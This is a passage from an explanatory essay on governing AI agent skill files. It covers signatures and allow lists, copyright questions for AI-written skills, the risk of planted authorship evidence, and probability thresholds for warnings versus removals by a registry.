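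Signatures work the same way. If Harbour's agents load only skills signed with Harbour's key, they will refuse a skill if its signature has been deleted. By contrast, a web search for skills written by R passes any skill in which it doesn't find R's mark, so deleting the mark gets the skill accepted. Harbour can refuse unknown files because it can review and sign any it needs, but someone searching the web has to decide what to do with millions of unmarked files.

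APM's allow list matches the name of a package's source, so if a Harbour developer copied Dana's skill into a harbour/ repository, the copy would pass. A reviewer would have to ask where the text came from. Microsoft's *Governance Guide* also warns that policy "does not constrain which LLM model an agent runs against", so Harbour couldn't use it to restrict a skill to one approved model.

Developers can also copy a folder by hand without running APM's install command. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, recommends using the agent's managed settings to allow only approved skills on company devices. The company should also record each skill's source, digest, owner and last review date. This is sensible advice because the agent's settings cover manual copies as well as installed packages.

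A signed skill can include an access rule without enforcing it. NVIDIA's signed skill cards include the geography for deployment, for example, but verifying the signature doesn't check where the user is.

If a company enforces a strict new rule by blocking violations immediately, it can stop legitimate projects, because the rule also applies to packages that developers installed legitimately before it existed. Microsoft's *Pilot a New Policy* warns administrators that "Half your repos already violate it" and tells them to begin with warnings.

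### When proof of AI authorship helps the copier

M's watermark could weaken Ana's copyright claim against Ben. Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?* (2024) cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US appeals court ruled in 2025 against copyright for purely AI-generated works. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2026. Ana's skill isn't purely AI-generated, but she only changed a number and added one short step. Ben could point to the watermark and argue that copyright doesn't protect most of what he copied.

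A skill written by hand has a better chance of copyright protection. Duan, citing the US Copyright Office, had asked what legal basis skill licences have if prompts aren't copyrightable. Fontana (2026), in *Licensing AI Agent Skills*, replied that the Office had said only that a prompt alone doesn't give a person enough control over the output to be its author. A sufficiently creative prompt may itself be copyrightable, and Fontana thinks at least some skill files are. A detailed skill that Ana wrote herself could therefore qualify, while text that M produced from a one-line request probably couldn't.

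Ana can't safely solve this problem by hiding M's involvement. If M is an OpenAI model, OpenAI's terms forbid her from presenting its output as human-generated.

A contract can help where copyright is doubtful, because a buyer may have promised not to share the skill even if the text is free to copy. The recipient code in a leaked copy is therefore more useful to Ana than proof that M wrote the draft, because the code can lead her to a buyer who accepted her terms.

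### Costs for other authors and users

Banning skills by origin would also give people a reason to plant evidence. If a registry removed skills written by R, a competitor could contribute a few paragraphs by R to Ana's open-source project and then report the project. Ana would find it hard to answer the false accusation if the detector were private. Requiring a company's own signature avoids this attack, because adding R's mark to a file doesn't supply the missing signature.

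A public registry that required a verified author for every skill would exclude anonymous authors, such as a hospital clerk who wants to help patients without being named. A private company can avoid this by signing the skill itself after review, without publishing the author's name. Anthropic forbids people to use its products to unmask anonymous individuals in order to harass, surveil or harm them, but that rule doesn't cover other companies' models.

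Requiring proof of origin would also slow sharing. GW OSPO describes a scientific-writing skill that people have adapted, and few of them would want to document which model wrote every sentence. According to the same essay, skills let people use expertise they don't have. Those users would lose the most if a registry blocked undocumented skills, because they would find it hardest to write a replacement.

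### How much proof each action needs

A wrong warning does less harm than a wrong takedown, so it needs less proof. Let p be the probability that a skill breaks the rule, B the benefit of acting if it does, and C the harm of acting if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C).

If a wrong private warning does a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for sending it is 20%. If wrongly removing a skill does nine times as much harm as a correct removal does good, the threshold for removal is 90%. These ratios are judgments, and a registry should set them before it looks at a particular case.

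If Ana's other evidence against Chloe gave even odds, a positive result from SkillTrace would raise the probability to about 87%, based on the method's error rates for full rewrites and clean-room controls. That would easily justify asking Chloe for an explanation but fall just short of the threshold for removal. A flag from a search of the whole registry would usually justify neither step.

Providers' current terms often let them act on less evidence. Anthropic may warn or suspend users it suspects of breaking the Usage Policy, although its Commercial Terms require a reasonable belief before it suspends a business customer for a violation. OpenAI may remove a shared GPT for any reason without notice. But anyone who files a copyright complaint with OpenAI must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and confirm, under penalty of perjury, that they own the right or represent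 its owner. These statements discourage lying, but Ana could make them sincerely if she trusted a bad detector.

Before removing a skill because of its origin, a registry should require two kinds of evidence that don't fail for the same reason, such as a dated record of the earlier skill and copied passages that a person has checked. It should let the publisher reply before the removal and appeal afterwards. But if a skill steals passwords, its contents justify immediate removal, whoever wrote it.

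In a US civil case, Ana would generally have to show that each part of her claim is more likely true than not. She would need to prove that she owns something the law protects and that Chloe copied it, or that Chloe broke a contract with her. A court could order N's provider to produce Chloe's session if the provider still had it. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, for example, treat customers' inputs and outputs as confidential but allow disclosure when the law requires it. Ana might therefore have to sue before she could see the best evidence for her claim.
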